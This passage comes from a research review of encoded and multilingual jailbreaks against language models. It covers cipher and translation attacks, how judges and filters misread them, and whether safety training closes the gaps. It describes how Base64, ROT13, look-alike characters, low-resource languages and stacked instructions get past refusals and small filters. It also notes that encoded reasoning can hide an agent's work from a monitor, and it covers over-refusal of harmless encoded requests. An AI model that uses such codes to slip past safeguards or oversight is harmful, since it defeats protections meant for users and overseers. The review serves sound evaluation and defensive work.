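This makes a shortage of safety training data a plausible cause, but AI companies may have private data in these languages. Such data could explain the drop in OpenAI's rates between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2. The newer models could also be better at applying refusals learned in English to other languages, which is the aim of several new training methods.

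Refusal also depends on a request's content. Akinode and colleagues rewrote standard requests to refer to African places and institutions before translating them, and models refused these versions least often. A model may have learned to refuse to help someone cheat on an exam but still help when the request names a local exam. Training on more translations of existing English data wouldn't fix that.

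### What translation does to the results

Translation quality matters less for single requests than one might expect from the conversation study. When Deng and colleagues replaced their native speakers' translations with Google Translate's, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate rose from 10.19% to 11.15%. A short request apparently keeps enough of its meaning despite translation errors. Errors may do more damage in a long conversation, where each message depends on the ones before.

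The quality of machine translation also varies between languages. Onuoha and colleagues describe a project that put Hausa and Swahili through the same steps, after which the Swahili text comfortably passed the project's quality threshold and the Hausa text fell below it. A model tested on such text could seem safer in Hausa simply because more of the requests had lost their meaning.

Akinode and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label the replies, and this judging has the same weakness. When three native speakers per language labeled a sample of 1,500 replies in six of the languages, GPT-4.1 agreed with them less often in lower-resource languages and in less widely supported scripts. The measured rates are therefore least reliable in those languages, where models also seem to be most exposed.

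## Whether the answers obtained are useful

A model that doesn't refuse a harmful request may still give the attacker nothing useful. It may misread the request, offer advice too general to act on, or invent the details. When Souly and colleagues reran a published Scots Gaelic jailbreak, for example, GPT-4 complied every time, but none of its answers were useful.

Few of the studies described so far checked whether the answers were useful, and checking could change how weak and strong models compare. If a code muddles a weak model's answers but not a strong one's, the strong model is more exposed even when both comply equally often.

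### The StrongREJECT score

Souly and colleagues built a set of 313 harmful requests and a way of scoring replies, and called the two together StrongREJECT. A grading model reads each request and reply, decides whether the reply is a refusal, and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. The score is:

**score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2**

*Refused* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Subtracting 1 from each original rating and dividing by 4 puts both ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

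Suppose a model has been trained to refuse cooking questions, but a jailbreak gets it to answer "How do I boil an egg?" with "Heat the egg in water until it is done." A grader might rate this answer 4 for convincing and 2 for specific, which rescale to 0.75 and 0.25. The score would be 1 × (0.75 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.5. A refusal would score 0.

The grading instructions also count a reply as a refusal if it contains nothing relevant or specific, so gibberish scores 0 too. That makes sense for measuring what an attacker gains, but a study of codes still needs a separate count of unclear replies. The score doesn't directly test correctness, so a detailed, confident mistake can score well.

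To check the score, the researchers paid five people to rate 1,361 replies. The StrongREJECT grader's average was within about 0.01 of the human average on the 0-to-1 scale. A simple search for refusal phrases, which several earlier papers had used, overrated replies by 0.48 on average. Its ranking of jailbreaks against GPT-3.5 Turbo also correlated negatively with the human ranking (−0.39).

### Two tests of what jailbreaks do to ability

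Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks make models more willing to answer harmful requests but also less capable. A jailbroken reply reflects both effects, so they ran two experiments in which willingness shouldn't matter.

In the first experiment, they sent harmful requests in 37 jailbreak formats, including Base64, ROT13 and four low-resource languages, to Dolphin, an open model whose makers had removed its safety training. Dolphin answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak, so differences in its scores between formats should reflect ability. In the second experiment, they put 171 harmless MMLU questions into the same formats and had GPT-4o answer them.

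The formats that drew the fewest refusals from three safety-trained models tended to lower Dolphin's scores the most in one experiment and GPT-4o's accuracy the most in the other.

Part of this relationship may come from how the researchers measured willingness. They searched for refusal phrases, and a model that can't read a code will often produce gibberish that contains none. An unreadable code would therefore score very well on preventing refusals and very badly on ability, even if it made no model more willing to help. The experiments still show that many formats reduce ability, but they are weaker evidence of a trade-off between getting past refusals and preserving ability.

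### When the judge decides the result

Searching for refusal phrases still produces misleading figures. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 requests from AdvBench. One attack translated each request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani and kept the best of the four results. The table shows this attack's average success rate under three ways of judging.

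| Way of judging | Success rate | Rank among the eight attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No listed refusal phrase in the reply | 96.0% | First |
| A classifier trained on human preferences | 62.7% | First |
| A Qwen3 model following the StrongREJECT instructions | 2.7% | Last |

The researchers read the 50 final replies from Vicuna, one of the models. In 31 of them, Vicuna had translated the request back into English instead of answering it. Such a reply need not contain a refusal phrase, but none of the 31 would have helped anyone.

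The 2.7% is not a reliable estimate for other models, because the researchers didn't validate their Qwen3 judge against independent human labels and small models are weak in these languages.

The same scoring could have reversed one of the main findings about codes, making GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model, look far more exposed than GPT-4. In Wei and colleagues' Base64 test, most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies were unclear. If none of those replies contained a refusal phrase, a phrase search would have raised the attack's success rate from 3% to 94% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and left it at 34% on GPT-4.

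More careful judges also make mistakes, and their effect depends on how often each kind of mistake occurs:

**reported rate = (true rate × share of real successes the judge catches) + ((1 − true rate) × share of failures it wrongly counts)**

Suppose a code actually works on 5% of requests to a weak model and 20% of requests to a strong one, and the judge catches 90% of the real successes on both. The weak model's failures are garbled, and the judge wrongly counts 30% of them as successes. The strong model's failures are clear refusals, and the judge wrongly counts only 2% of them. The reported rates would be 33% for the weak model and about 20% for the strong one, so the weak model would wrongly appear more exposed. These numbers are invented, but Chouldechova and colleagues show in general that a judge with different error rates on different systems can bias a comparison between them. Such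 a difference is likely in tests of codes, because weak and strong models fail in different ways.

Repeated attempts make false alarms more damaging. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues calculate that if a judge mistakes 1% of failed attempts for successes, and each request is tried 50 independent times, the judge will report success on 39.5% of requests even if every attempt failed. In one experiment, they sent Llama 2 7B each request 100 times with no jailbreak. The phrase search counted a success on every request, and the Qwen3 judge on 50%. An informal manual review found successes on about 42%.

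Other studies from 2026 describe similar problems. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* found that elaborate jailbreaks often produce harmful-sounding text that strays from the original request, which earlier judges count as a success. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* compared six ways of judging and used a judge model without safety training, because an ordinary one may refuse to process harmful text. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* concludes that a reported success rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack. Its alternative method gives the judge several simpler tasks and is designed to avoid counting false successes, even though it will miss some real ones.

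Judges also disagree because they measure different things. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a range of definitions of a successful jailbreak, from any reply that isn't a refusal to a correct, complete answer with its steps in a workable order. A developer testing whether safety training worked may reasonably use the first, since even a failed attempt to help breaks the model's rules. Someone estimating the danger of technical instructions needs something closer to the second. For harassment, the text itself can do the harm, so its factual accuracy hardly matters.

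### The jailbreak tax

One way to avoid these judging problems is to use questions with known answers. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, did this by making models refuse harmless questions, breaking the refusals with jailbreaks, and marking the answers. They defined the jailbreak tax as the share of normal accuracy that is lost:

**jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / baseline accuracy**

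If a model normally gets 80% of the questions right and gets 60% right under a jailbreak, the tax is the 20-point drop divided by 80, or 25%. The researchers calculated jailbroken accuracy only over replies that weren't refusals, so a jailbreak that rarely worked could still have a low tax.

They used three methods to create the refusals:

- They instructed Llama 3.1 models not to answer questions on mathematics or biology.
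- They trained two of those models on examples of refusals in these subjects.
- They reworded school mathematics problems so that Claude 3.5 Haiku would refuse them without any extra training, for example by asking it to add bombs instead of apples.

The third method needed a control, since odd wording might itself make a problem harder. The researchers wrote matching versions about unicorns and magic potions and used Claude's accuracy on those as the baseline.

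Jailbreaks differed greatly in how much they reduced the models' accuracy. Some barely reduced it, which shows that the added refusals hadn't damaged the underlying ability. Others cut accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. Claude lost up to 26% on the reworded problems. How often a jailbreak got past the refusals was a poor guide to how good the answers were.

Answers lost the most accuracy under jailbreaks in which another model keeps rephrasing the request. Yet in Souly and colleagues' tests, this kind of attack got some of the highest StrongREJECT scores. The two results are compatible because a reply can be specific and convincing but still get the arithmetic wrong.

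None of the eight attacks was a cipher. The closest was translation, for which Nikolić and colleagues used Chinese, Serbian and Swahili as examples of high-, medium- and low-resource languages. On the hardest level of a set of competition problems, translation cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B by more than 40%, which implies a fall from 44.5% to below about 27%. Some of that loss could come from translation errors, and some from the model reasoning less well about problems in other languages.

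The researchers also compared Llama 3.1 at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found that, for most attacks, the tax stayed about as high in the larger models, including the largest. Harder problems did not consistently carry a higher tax either. For the attacks with the highest tax, it was greatest on grade-school problems.

### Claude models under 28 jailbreaks

In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion about capability. They tested five Claude models on 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them ciphers. Most of the 28 came from experienced outside testers who had attacked Anthropic's safeguards, and the rest came from published research.

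They applied each jailbreak to harmless multiple-choice questions from five science benchmarks, mostly in biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of prompting the model, such as asking it to decode the text first or to rule out wrong answers, and kept the best result. This imitates an attacker who adjusts the prompt to get better answers.

The average relative loss of accuracy under the jailbreaks fell from 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, to 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort. In percentage points, the loss fell from 20.4 to 7.1. The table gives each model's normal accuracy, its average accuracy under the jailbreaks, and the relative loss.

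| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5 | Loss | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6% → 39.1% | 39% | 92.4% → 87.3% | 6% |
| WMDP (biology knowledge) | 82.2% → 55.1% | 33% | 89.9% → 87.8% | 2% |
| VCT (virology) | 47.9% → 32.7% | 32% | 71.9% → 67.4% | 6% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7% → 37.5% | 30% | 66.7% → 66.7% | 0% |
| CloningScenarios (multi-step cloning problems) | 57.6% → 39.7% | 31% | 97.0% → 73.2% | 25% |

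Most of Opus's remaining accuracy loss came from CloningScenarios. Without it, the average loss would be about 3.5%. Opus did far better than Haiku on these problems under a jailbreak, but its lead without one was even larger, so it lost more percentage points than Haiku did. The questions are also long, and encoding them can add many thousands of tokens. Across all 28 jailbreaks, those that added more tokens generally reduced accuracy more.

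Extra thinking probably accounts for part of the improvement. Without it, Opus 4.6's average loss, calculated from the published accuracies, is about 11%, close to the figure for Opus 4.5.

These figures may understate the gap between weak and strong models. The answer options were in plain text, so a model that couldn't decode a question could still guess among the four options and be right about 25% of the time. If we count only accuracy above that level, Haiku's loss on WMDP is 47% instead of 33%, while Opus's is 3% instead of 2%.

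### Decoding and reasoning

Better decoding explains much of the difference between the models. In GPQA transcripts from Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, Zhu and colleagues found that decoding success correlated strongly with accuracy (r = 0.793). Opus 4.5 could read four ciphers that Haiku could not. The stronger models also lost almost no accuracy with Base64 and Morse code, though a few elaborate codes still lowered every model's accuracy considerably.

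Accuracy fell more on reasoning tasks than on tasks that mainly require recall. The average loss across all models was 21.8% on GPQA, where working through the problem raises accuracy most, and 12.0% on WMDP, where it hardly helps. Haiku was an exception. It lost about as much on recall as on reasoning, presumably because it often failed to decode the question and so never reasoned about it. The researchers treat the pattern as suggestive, since they had only five benchmarks and these differ in other ways too.

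A model that decodes a question can usually do the rest of its work in plain English, which seems to be much easier than continuing to work in code. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Guo, Sleight and Roger, which found that models reasoned poorly when they had to write their reasoning in a cipher, even one they could translate accurately.

In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave open-ended biology tasks to a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful. It worked as an agent, searching the web and delegating to other copies of itself. By default, it decoded the instructions once and continued in plain text, which an outside monitor could easily have read. So for the ciphers, the researchers told it to encode everything except its web searches. Its score fell by an average of 40% across nine jailbreaks, five of them ciphers, but by only 1.7% with ROT13. The agent kept reverting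 to plain text, so the test doesn't show how much its score would have fallen if it had followed the encoding instruction throughout.

### Why the two studies disagree

Nikolić and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduced performance about as much in larger models as in smaller ones, while Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduced it much less in more capable models. Both results could be right, because the studies tested different models, attacks and prompts.

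The Llama models covered a narrower and lower range of ability than the Claude models. The largest scored 82.8% on WMDP, against 79.2% for the 70B version and 69.5% for the smallest. Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the Claude models, scored 82.2%. The two studies didn't use exactly the same questions or prompts, but the scores suggest that the strongest model in the earlier study was about as capable as the weakest in the later one. The earlier study also came before most of the models that reason at length before answering.

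A code preserves the whole question, so a model that decodes it perfectly can answer as if there had been no jailbreak. Rephrasing may lose part of the question or bury it in distracting text, and even a more capable model can't recover lost information. However, Nikolić and colleagues told the rephrasing models to leave the question unchanged, so lost information probably isn't the whole explanation.

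Prompting may also have widened the gap between the Claude models. Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking most often did best when told to decode first, whereas Haiku most often did best with a direct question. A single fixed prompt would have hidden some of what the stronger model could do. The earlier study made no comparable search for the best prompt.

The studies also treated refusals differently. Zhu and colleagues calculated accuracy over every question, so if a suspicious-looking jailbreak made a model refuse a harmless question, the refusal counted as lost accuracy. Nikolić and colleagues left refusals out of their calculation.

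Zhu and colleagues' result is the better guide to encoded jailbreaks, because most of the jailbreaks they used were ciphers and the models they tested were much newer. But the result comes from one company's models, and other kinds of jailbreak may not follow the same trend.

### Keeping ability is not complying more often

These results show that stronger models keep more of their ability when working in a code, but not that they comply with harmful requests more often. The benchmark questions were harmless, and Zhu and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy separately from how often each jailbreak got past safeguards. They note that most of the 28 jailbreaks didn't get past Anthropic's current filters.

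The Claude results cover two parts of the formula for success, the chance of decoding and the chance that the answer is useful, but not the chance that the model doesn't refuse. Average accuracy under a jailbreak across the five benchmarks was about 41% for Haiku 4.5 and about 76% for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, which is 1.9 times as high. If harmful requests followed the same pattern, Opus would give useful harmful answers more often than Haiku unless it complied with at least 47% fewer of the requests.

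Drops that large do happen, as they did for OpenAI's models in African languages between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2. But developers can no longer rely on a code to degrade the answers when the model fails to refuse.

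## Whether later safety training closed the gap

If a strong model can answer well in an encoding, its developer depends on it to refuse harmful requests in that encoding. Developers have had more than three years to work on this since Wei and colleagues published their Base64 results.

### Base64 from GPT-4 to GPT-4o

Three studies measured how often a leading OpenAI model answered harmful requests in Base64.

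| Study | Model | Requests | Wording added to the request | Who judged the replies | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | GPT-4, spring 2023 | 32 from developers' own testing | Asked for a reply in Base64 | The researchers | 34% |
| Yong and colleagues | GPT-4, June 2023 version | 520 from AdvBench | Followed Wei and colleagues | The researchers | 0.2% |
| Handa and colleagues | GPT-4o | 50 from AdvBench | A sentence nudging the model to answer | GPT-4o-mini | 10% |

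Both later rates are well below the first, but the three figures don't establish a trend. The nudges and the automatic judge could both have raised GPT-4o's 10% rate, so it doesn't show that Base64 became more effective again after June 2023.

Handa and colleagues' GPT-4o result doesn't clearly show an improvement on spring 2023. When Wei and colleagues let GPT-4 reply to Base64 requests in plain English, it answered only 9% of them. Handa and colleagues' published Base64 decoding prompt doesn't ask for an encoded reply. If their jailbreak prompts didn't either, 9% is the fairer comparison, and GPT-4o did about as well as GPT-4 had, though with a nudge added.

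The fall in Base64's success rate between spring and June 2023 is easier to believe. Yong and colleagues also retested the popular role-play jailbreak from the earlier study, and it still worked on 56% of requests, compared with 75% before. If their requests had been easier to refuse, or their labels stricter, role play's success rate should have fallen about as steeply as Base64's. This supports their suspicion that OpenAI had added protection against Base64 in particular.

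Whatever OpenAI did seems to have been narrow, since GPT-4 from the same month still gave many harmful answers in a Caesar cipher and in Zulu.

We also can't tell what GPT-4 had learned to refuse. It refused 518 of the 520 Base64 requests, but it may have done so because it decoded them and detected the harmful content, or just because they were in Base64. Yong and colleagues sent no harmless requests in Base64, so their results fit both explanations.

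### Safety training in more languages

The most obvious fix is to add examples in the missing forms to safety training. This works well against the forms developers think of. It is harder to know whether a model will also refuse harmful requests in forms the training left out, and the best evidence on this comes from research on languages.

Neuwinger and colleagues started with 2,000 harmful English requests and turned each into a template by replacing the words that made it harmful with labeled blanks. The egg question, for example, would become something like "How do I [method] an [ingredient]?" They had a language model translate the templates into 43 other languages, then fill the blanks with harmful terms in some copies and harmless ones in others. A template with blanks is not itself harmful, so the model was less likely to refuse to translate it.

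They trained several small chat models on a mix of this data and ordinary instructions. The models learned to refuse the harmful versions and answer the harmless ones. In a second stage, the models learned from pairs of their own replies in which one was better than the other.

The tests used a separate set of harmful requests in 59 non-English languages, 16 of which were left out of training. The table shows average attack success rates before and after both stages of training, and the share of harmless non-English requests that each model refused.

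| Model | Attack success, trained languages | Attack success, left-out languages | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% | 4.5% → 5.3% |
| Apertus 8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% | 10.3% → 6.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% | 2.7% → 19.8% |

The languages left out of the training ended up almost as well protected as those included. Some, such as Bosnian, which is nearly the same as Croatian, have close relatives in the training data. Basque and Georgian have none, but Llama's rates still fell from 29.2% to 1.5% in Basque and from 21.3% to 2.2% in Georgian.

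This is much better than the result Shen and colleagues got in 2024, when balanced safety examples lowered Llama 2's average harmful rate in low-resource languages by only about ten points. The difference could be because the newer models had probably seen more text in these languages during pretraining, or because the newer safety data was more varied. The newer result is evidence against the idea that developers have to cover every language separately.

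Zulu was again an exception. The training had not included Zulu or Hausa. Apertus gave harmful answers to 12.4% of the Zulu requests before training and 9.7% after, and its rate in Hausa fell only from 11.1% to 6.9%. Llama's rate in Zulu fell much further, from 26.9% to 6.4%, but Zulu was still its worst language.

Including a language in the training didn't always lower the rate in that language, either. Olmo's rate in Amharic, which was included, rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. One possible reason is that Olmo wrote little usable Amharic before training and more afterwards. That would raise the rate even if Olmo refused just as often, much as better decoding raises the rate for ciphers.

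The training also made Olmo about seven times as likely to refuse harmless requests in languages other than English. For all three models, the first stage of training raised over-refusal and the second brought it down again, though it stayed high for Olmo. Training also lowered Llama's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 84.0% to 68.5%. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the ordinary instructions they mixed in weren't good enough, so a company with better data might avoid much of this loss.

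Other training methods have left larger gaps. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports results for two standard methods on Qwen-3-8B, a small Alibaba model, tested with Deng and colleagues' requests. Training the model to imitate good replies cut attack success from 14.0% to 6.0% in Italian and from 13.3% to 5.7% in Korean, but raised it from 19.7% to 35.9% in Javanese. In Swahili, attack success stayed at about 95% under both methods. No other language started above 23%, so errors in judging the Swahili replies may partly explain that figure. Even so, an average across the languages would have shown a modest improvement and hidden the lack of progress in Swahili.

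### Do refusals carry over between codes?

Refusal training may carry over more easily between languages than between codes. Aziz and colleagues found that the internal pattern separating harmful from harmless requests was partly shared across languages, so training a model to refuse in one language may partly work in another. By contrast, a model may have to decode a cipher letter by letter before it reaches familiar language.

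A direct test would be to train a model to refuse harmful requests in some codes, then test it on other codes it can read equally well. Neither Handa and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues did this, but both studies offer indirect evidence.

GPT-4o could read five of the codes in Handa and colleagues' study at least 92% of the time. It complied with an average of 19% of harmful requests in the three well-known codes, which were Base64, ROT13 and leetspeak (swapping letters for similar-looking digits and symbols). It complied with 40% in each of the other two, reversed words and word substitution. If OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to refuse requests in the well-known codes, as Handa and colleagues suspect, the training carried over only partly to the other two. Familiarity may not fully explain the difference, though, because word substitution leaves much of the request in plain English.

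Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of disguising letters. One replaced them with look-alike characters from other alphabets, and the other with bold mathematical letters, which look almost normal to a person but which a computer stores as different characters. They tested both on the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter open model that could read either form.

In plain text, Tülu 3 refused 95% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones. With look-alike characters, it refused 93% of harmful requests and 51% of harmless ones. With the bold letters, it refused only 44% of harmful requests and 6% of harmless ones. So the same safety training led to too many refusals with look-alike characters and too few with bold letters. Zhang and colleagues counted only refusals, so we don't know how many of the replies to harmful requests in bold letters were harmful.

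The Allen Institute also released copies of Tülu 3 from each stage of its later training, and comparing them shows what each stage changed. The model went through the usual three stages, training on example replies, then on pairs of replies, then with rewards. None was designed to counter encoded jailbreaks. The table shows refusal rates after each stage, with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests per test.

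| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text, harmful | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Plain text, harmless | 45% | 17% | 16% |
| Look-alike characters, harmful | 99% | 90% | 94% |
| Look-alike characters, harmless | 79% | 61% | 48% |
| Harm gap in plain text (points) | 55 | 79 | 80 |
| Harm gap with look-alike characters (points) | 20 | 29 | 46 |

The harm gap, the difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests, grew by about 25 points in both disguised and plain text. The model got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in disguised text, but the harm gap there was still about 35 points smaller than in plain text.

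Nearly all of the improvement from the later training came from answering more of the harmless requests. The refusal rate for disguised harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, so researchers who sent only harmful requests would have missed the improvement and might have concluded that the training did slight damage.

These results come from one family of small models and mainly from one disguise. The gap also grew with two others that Zhang and colleagues tried, but Tülu 3 often just repeated the encoded text. Their judge tended to count these repetitions as refusals, so the researchers didn't treat those figures as reliable.

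Codes that users invent are even harder for developers to prepare for. In September 2026, Rivasseau reported that frontier models can learn a new cipher from the prompt alone, and that their refusals are weaker when they use it.

### Teaching a model to reason about a policy

Ordinary safety training shows a model many requests with suitable replies, from which it must infer the underlying rule. In December 2024, OpenAI described deliberative alignment, a four-step method that teaches the rule directly.

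1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gives the model a range of requests along with the relevant parts of its safety policy, and collects the model's written reasoning and answers. A second model that can also see the policy helps select the good ones.
3. It removes the policy text from the prompts and trains the model on the reasoning and answers that remain. The model has to learn what the policy says, because it can no longer look it up.
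4. The model practices on more requests, and the second model rewards answers that follow the policy.

This should work well against encoded requests, because a policy applies to what a request means, whatever its form. For example, o1 decoded a ROT13 request and refused it.

OpenAI found that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at both refusing harmful requests that used jailbreaks and answering harmless requests that sound alarming. It also reported "strong generalization to out-of-distribution safety scenarios", meaning situations unlike those in the training data. But o1 differed from the other models in much more than its safety training, so we can't tell from this comparison how much that training contributed.

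Another reason for caution is that these tests used jailbreaks designed for models that didn't reason about a policy, as the blogger thezvi pointed out in *On Deliberative Alignment*. New attacks might target the reasoning itself. Harder codes may already do this to some extent, since reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more vulnerable to layered ciphers in Nguyen, Zhao and colleagues' tests. Anthropic may have trained that model differently, so this doesn't show that OpenAI's method has the same weakness.

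### How far English reasoning carries

BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”*, a small project, tested how well this kind of training carries over from English to other languages. It compared a model before training with versions trained on safety reasoning in English, on translated requests, and on translated requests with translated reasoning. The table shows the average safety rate on two sets of requests, where 1 is perfect.

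| Training | StrongREJECT requests, five languages | JailbreakBench requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.374 | 0.570 |
| English only | 0.660 | 0.754 |
| Translated requests | 0.805 | 0.832 |
| Translated requests and reasoning | 0.826 | 0.842 |

English training alone produced about two thirds of the total improvement, so the model applied some of what it learned to other languages. Translating the requests produced most of the rest, and translating the reasoning added little. A safety rate doesn't measure how a model handles harmless requests, so a model that had only become more cautious would also have scored well.

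Training a model to copy a reasoning model's refusals may be much less effective than teaching it the reasoning. Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained three small open models to imitate the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini, and this made them less safe (*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*).

OpenAI trained its open model GPT-OSS-20B with deliberative alignment, so the model gives a better idea of what policy reasoning achieves in a finished product. In Neuwinger and colleagues' tests, it answered none of the original English requests and only 0.4% of the translated ones, leaving almost no language gap. When they put culturally adapted versions of the requests inside ten published jailbreak prompts, it answered 0.2% of them.

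But its refusal rate on harmless requests, already high at 31.8%, rose to 56.0% with the same jailbreak prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B also answered 0.4% of the translated harmful requests, but it refused only 3.5% of the harmless ones, or 31.1% with the jailbreak prompts. So a model can be hard to attack in many languages without refusing nearly as many harmless requests.

### Attacks that work in combination

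In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (April 2026) reached a much less favorable conclusion about the same OpenAI model. They combined up to three kinds of instruction about the role the model should take and the form of its reply, none of which was an encoding. The reported success rate was 14.3% for one of them alone and 71.4% for all three together.

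Shida and colleagues see this as support for mismatched generalization. They argue that the model had learned to resist each trick but not the combination, and that no developer can train on every combination. They also offer a version of the overload explanation, in which following several demanding instructions leaves the model less able to reason about safety.

The two percentages are weaker evidence than they appear. The test had 70 requests, ten in each of seven categories of harm, but the percentages match the number of categories in which the attack worked, one of seven and five of seven, so they don't show how many of the 70 requests got a harmful answer. With only seven categories, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The published comparison tests only one of the three instructions alone, so it doesn't establish that the model could resist each of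 the other two alone. Adding the third instruction to the most effective pair made no difference.

Neuwinger and colleagues' low rates don't contradict Shida and colleagues' study, because Neuwinger and colleagues used published jailbreak prompts, while Shida and colleagues wrote a new combination. A model could easily resist the published prompts and fail on the new combination. But instructions that push a model toward a particular kind of reply also create competing objectives, so this is only indirect evidence about codes. The closest parallel is in Handa and colleagues' study, where adding a second simple code to word substitution nearly doubled the attack success rate against GPT-4o.

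Shida and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning makes harmful answers less likely without removing the ability to produce them. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) similarly traces unsafe behavior in models with this kind of training to the base model. If that is right, a new code only has to make the learned refusal less likely, because the model can already produce the harmful answer.

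### Harmless requests in code

Training models to refuse more encoded requests may also make them refuse more harmless ones. To test this, Handa and colleagues rewrote their 50 harmful requests by hand, keeping the alarming words but making the requests safe. For example, a question about poisoning someone's food became one about neutralizing a poison. They then put the new requests into five unusual or invented codes and counted how often GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash wrongly treated them as unsafe.

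Gemini with word substitution had the highest rate, at 16% (eight of 50 requests). With so few requests, the true rate could plausibly be between about 8% and 29%. Handa and colleagues had set Google's safety setting to its strictest level, so some of these errors may have come from a separate filter rather than the model.

GPT-4o's errors were most common with reversed words and word substitution, the two codes it read best. Gemini made few errors with the codes it could hardly read. This makes sense if the models were reacting to words such as "poison", which they had to decode first. A model could therefore start to refuse more harmless requests in a code simply because it had learned to read that code.

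In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B refused nearly every harmless request written in look-alike characters. The instructions about the encoding caused most of these refusals, so the model seems to have reacted to the format rather than to any particular word. Being better at reading such text might help with this kind of error, whereas a model that overreacts to alarming words needs to get better at judging the whole request.

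The 16% figure doesn't cover Base64 or ROT13, because the over-refusal test left them out. Developers are most likely to have included these codes in safety training, and people use them most often for ordinary purposes. There is also no plain-English figure to compare it with, so we can't tell how many of the eight requests Gemini would have refused in plain English.

Models may also refuse to decode harmful messages. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* found that models decoded harmful instructions in easy ciphers less accurately than harmless text. GPT-4o's share of exactly correct answers was six percentage points lower for the harmful instructions. The researchers interpreted this as an early refusal and would have preferred the models to decode the message, recognize the harm and respond with care. For example, a security analyst who finds a suspicious Base64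 string in a log file needs to know what it says, especially if it is harmful.

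## Filters that cannot read what the model can read

Many companies use filters in addition to refusal training. An input filter reads each request before the model answers it, an output filter reads the reply, and either can block the exchange. A company can update a filter without retraining the model, so filters are a quick way to respond to a new jailbreak.

Filters are usually much smaller than the models they protect, because they have to check all the traffic, nearly all of it harmless, without adding much cost or delay. Small filters are often bad at reading encoded text. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter filter from Meta. The filter blocked 82% of harmful requests in plain English but only 33% in Zulu, 5% in a Caesar cipher and 3% in Base64. Meta built it from Llama 3.1 8B, which couldn't decode any of the Base64 requests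 in Handa and colleagues' study.

Wei and colleagues proposed safety-capability parity with this problem in mind. If they were right, a filter as capable as the model should do much better than a less capable one.

### Three filters around one model

Huang and colleagues tested this by putting three filters around Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The filters were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and a second copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each prompted to check both the input and the output for unsafe content. Each filter received the whole conversation.

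The researchers then attacked the protected model with an invented code that replaced letters with two-digit numbers, allowing six attempts per request. They also sent 100 clearly harmless requests in code, once each.

| Filter | Attack success rate | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | about 65% | 12% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | near 0% | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 64% | 0% |

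Haiku stopped almost every attack, but only because it blocked almost every encoded request, harmless or not. GPT-4o-mini stopped few attacks and still blocked about one in eight harmless requests.

The Sonnet filter could read the code as well as the model it protected, since both were Sonnet. It blocked no harmless requests, but it lowered the attack success rate by only 10 points, about as much as the much weaker GPT-4o-mini did. It also tripled the cost, because each reply now took three calls to Sonnet instead of one. Huang and colleagues were surprised that equal capability was not enough, though Wei and colleagues had said only that it would probably be necessary.

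A filter that is a copy of the model probably shares its weaknesses. If the code made Sonnet less likely to recognize a request as harmful when answering it, it could have had the same effect when Sonnet was judging the request. The filters also followed the style of Llama Guard, which gives its verdict immediately, so they may not have written out the decoded text first. Bin Safi's small models refused more often when they wrote out the decoded text before responding.

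All three filters were general-purpose models following a prompt. A filter trained for the job might have done better with the same reading ability.

### Unread, or read and let through?

A filter may let an encoded request through because it failed to decode the meaning, or because it decoded the meaning and still returned "safe". Both failures count equally toward the attack success rate, but the first requires a filter that is better at decoding requests, while the second requires better training on what to block.

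In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these failures apart by examining the internal activity of two filters, Llama Guard 3 and the Allen Institute's WildGuard. As a filter processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. The researchers used a probe, a formula that multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. They chose the weights so that the total was high for harmful prompts in plain English and low for harmless ones.

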